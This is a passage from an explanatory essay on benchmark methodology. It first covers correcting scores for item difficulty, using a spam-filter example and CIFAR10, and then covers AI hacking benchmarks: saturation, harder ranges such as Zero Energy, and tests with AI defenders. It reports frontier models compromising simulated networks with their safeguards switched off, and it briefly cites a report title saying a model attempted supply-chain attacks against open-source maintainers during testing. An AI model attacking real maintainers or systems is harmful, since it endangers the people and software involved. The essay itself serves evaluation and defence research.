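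A milder version occurs whenever a new set contains more hard items than the old one. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, correct for this by splitting the items into difficulty bands. An item's difficulty is the average error that a group of earlier systems made on it. If *p*(*h*) is the share of items in band *h* and *R*(*h*) is the detector's accuracy there, then

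accuracy = sum of *p*(*h*) × *R*(*h*) over all bands

The invented table below applies this to one spam filter.

| Difficulty | Share of ordinary spam | Share of the new test | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 30% | 99% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 90% |
| Hard | 5% | 40% | 50% |

The filter catches 95.2% of ordinary spam but 76.7% of the spam in the new test, and the whole drop comes from the different mix of spam. A tester who has only the new results can calculate the 95.2% by multiplying each figure in the last column by that type's share of ordinary spam and adding the products.

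Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tried this on CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object. A neural network scored 77.1% on the ordinary collection, and the same kind of network scored 69.1% when they trained and tested it on a version with extra hard pictures. By reweighting the bands, they estimated that the second network would score 76.4% on ordinary pictures, and it actually scored 76.7%. Almost all of the apparent eight-point drop came from the harder test.

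The original set also revealed lower performance on ordinary pictures. A simpler network trained on the harder mix scored 33.8% on them, compared with 43.2% for one trained on the ordinary mix. Developers who train a spam filter mainly on evasive messages should check that it still catches plain ones.

The correction works only if the items in each band are typical of that band in the original collection. When the researchers also balanced the number of pictures of each type, one estimate was 78.8%, compared with a measured score of 75.0%. The correction doesn't work for filter A in the earlier example, because the hard set contains nothing that A catches.

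If the mix changed because spammers shifted to hard messages, 76.7% is the right figure for current protection, though the corrected 95.2% still shows that the filter hasn't got worse. Difficulty ratings also go out of date, because the older systems that supplied them may easily catch a trick aimed at this year's filter.

### Fixed targets in hacking benchmarks

The same questions apply when the system being tested is the attacker. Most hacking benchmarks use fixed targets, which are in effect defenders that don't adapt. Many are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents' success rate on one common type rose from 6% to over 75% in twenty months, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93% of Cybench, a widely used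 set, on its first attempt. According to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, Anthropic's later Mythos model was the first to complete every Cybench task.

This rise was real progress. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent the exercises they had earlier set for people. The people, who had chatbots from August 2025 and up to eight hours, almost never solved the harder exercises. The agent solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

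But a test can no longer rank strong models once they all score near 100%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that early comparisons made Mythos Preview look close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because the benchmarks were nearly saturated and partly because some testers had used an earlier version of Mythos. The released version was much better at developing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. New tests saturate quickly too. In July, evaluators in Britain and the United States used ExploitBench, which measures that skill, to compare the Chinese model Kimi K3 with others (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on it, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

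Evaluators have responded with harder targets. *FrontierCyber*, from the security company Irregular, describes a benchmark that uses real systems with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for two OpenAI models.

| Difficulty label | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra was clearly better, and the unsolved top level leaves room to measure its successors. The difficulty labels are less convincing, since GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on tasks labeled easy than on those labeled hard. A correction based on these labels could mislead.

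AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) says AISI spent five months building the range and had expected it to stay difficult for some time. Testers can still compare models with 100% success rates by cost and time. The median cost of a solution was about $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

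These results don't show how the models would do against a defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended, and no security team was responding. Defenders also have access to similar models. AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration errors in a copy of their own research platform and fixed several real problems. Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests of attackers alone leave out the help models give defenders, and that evaluators now need targets with active defenders, even though these cost more to build.

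Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues built such a test by putting AI defenders on the simulated networks. An AI attacker achieved between 41% and 100% of its goals without defenders, depending on the network, and between 0% and 55% with them. In one military exercise, the defenders reduced the number of machines it took over from all 16 to none. In a company scenario, it still took over more than half as many machines as it did without defenders, but progressed at a third of the speed. The company that led the work also develops one of the defending models, so an outside replication would be valuable.

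The team argues that such a test stays difficult because better models help both attackers and defenders. This solves saturation but brings back the Red Queen problem, so evaluators would still have to run each new attacker against dated copies of earlier defenders.
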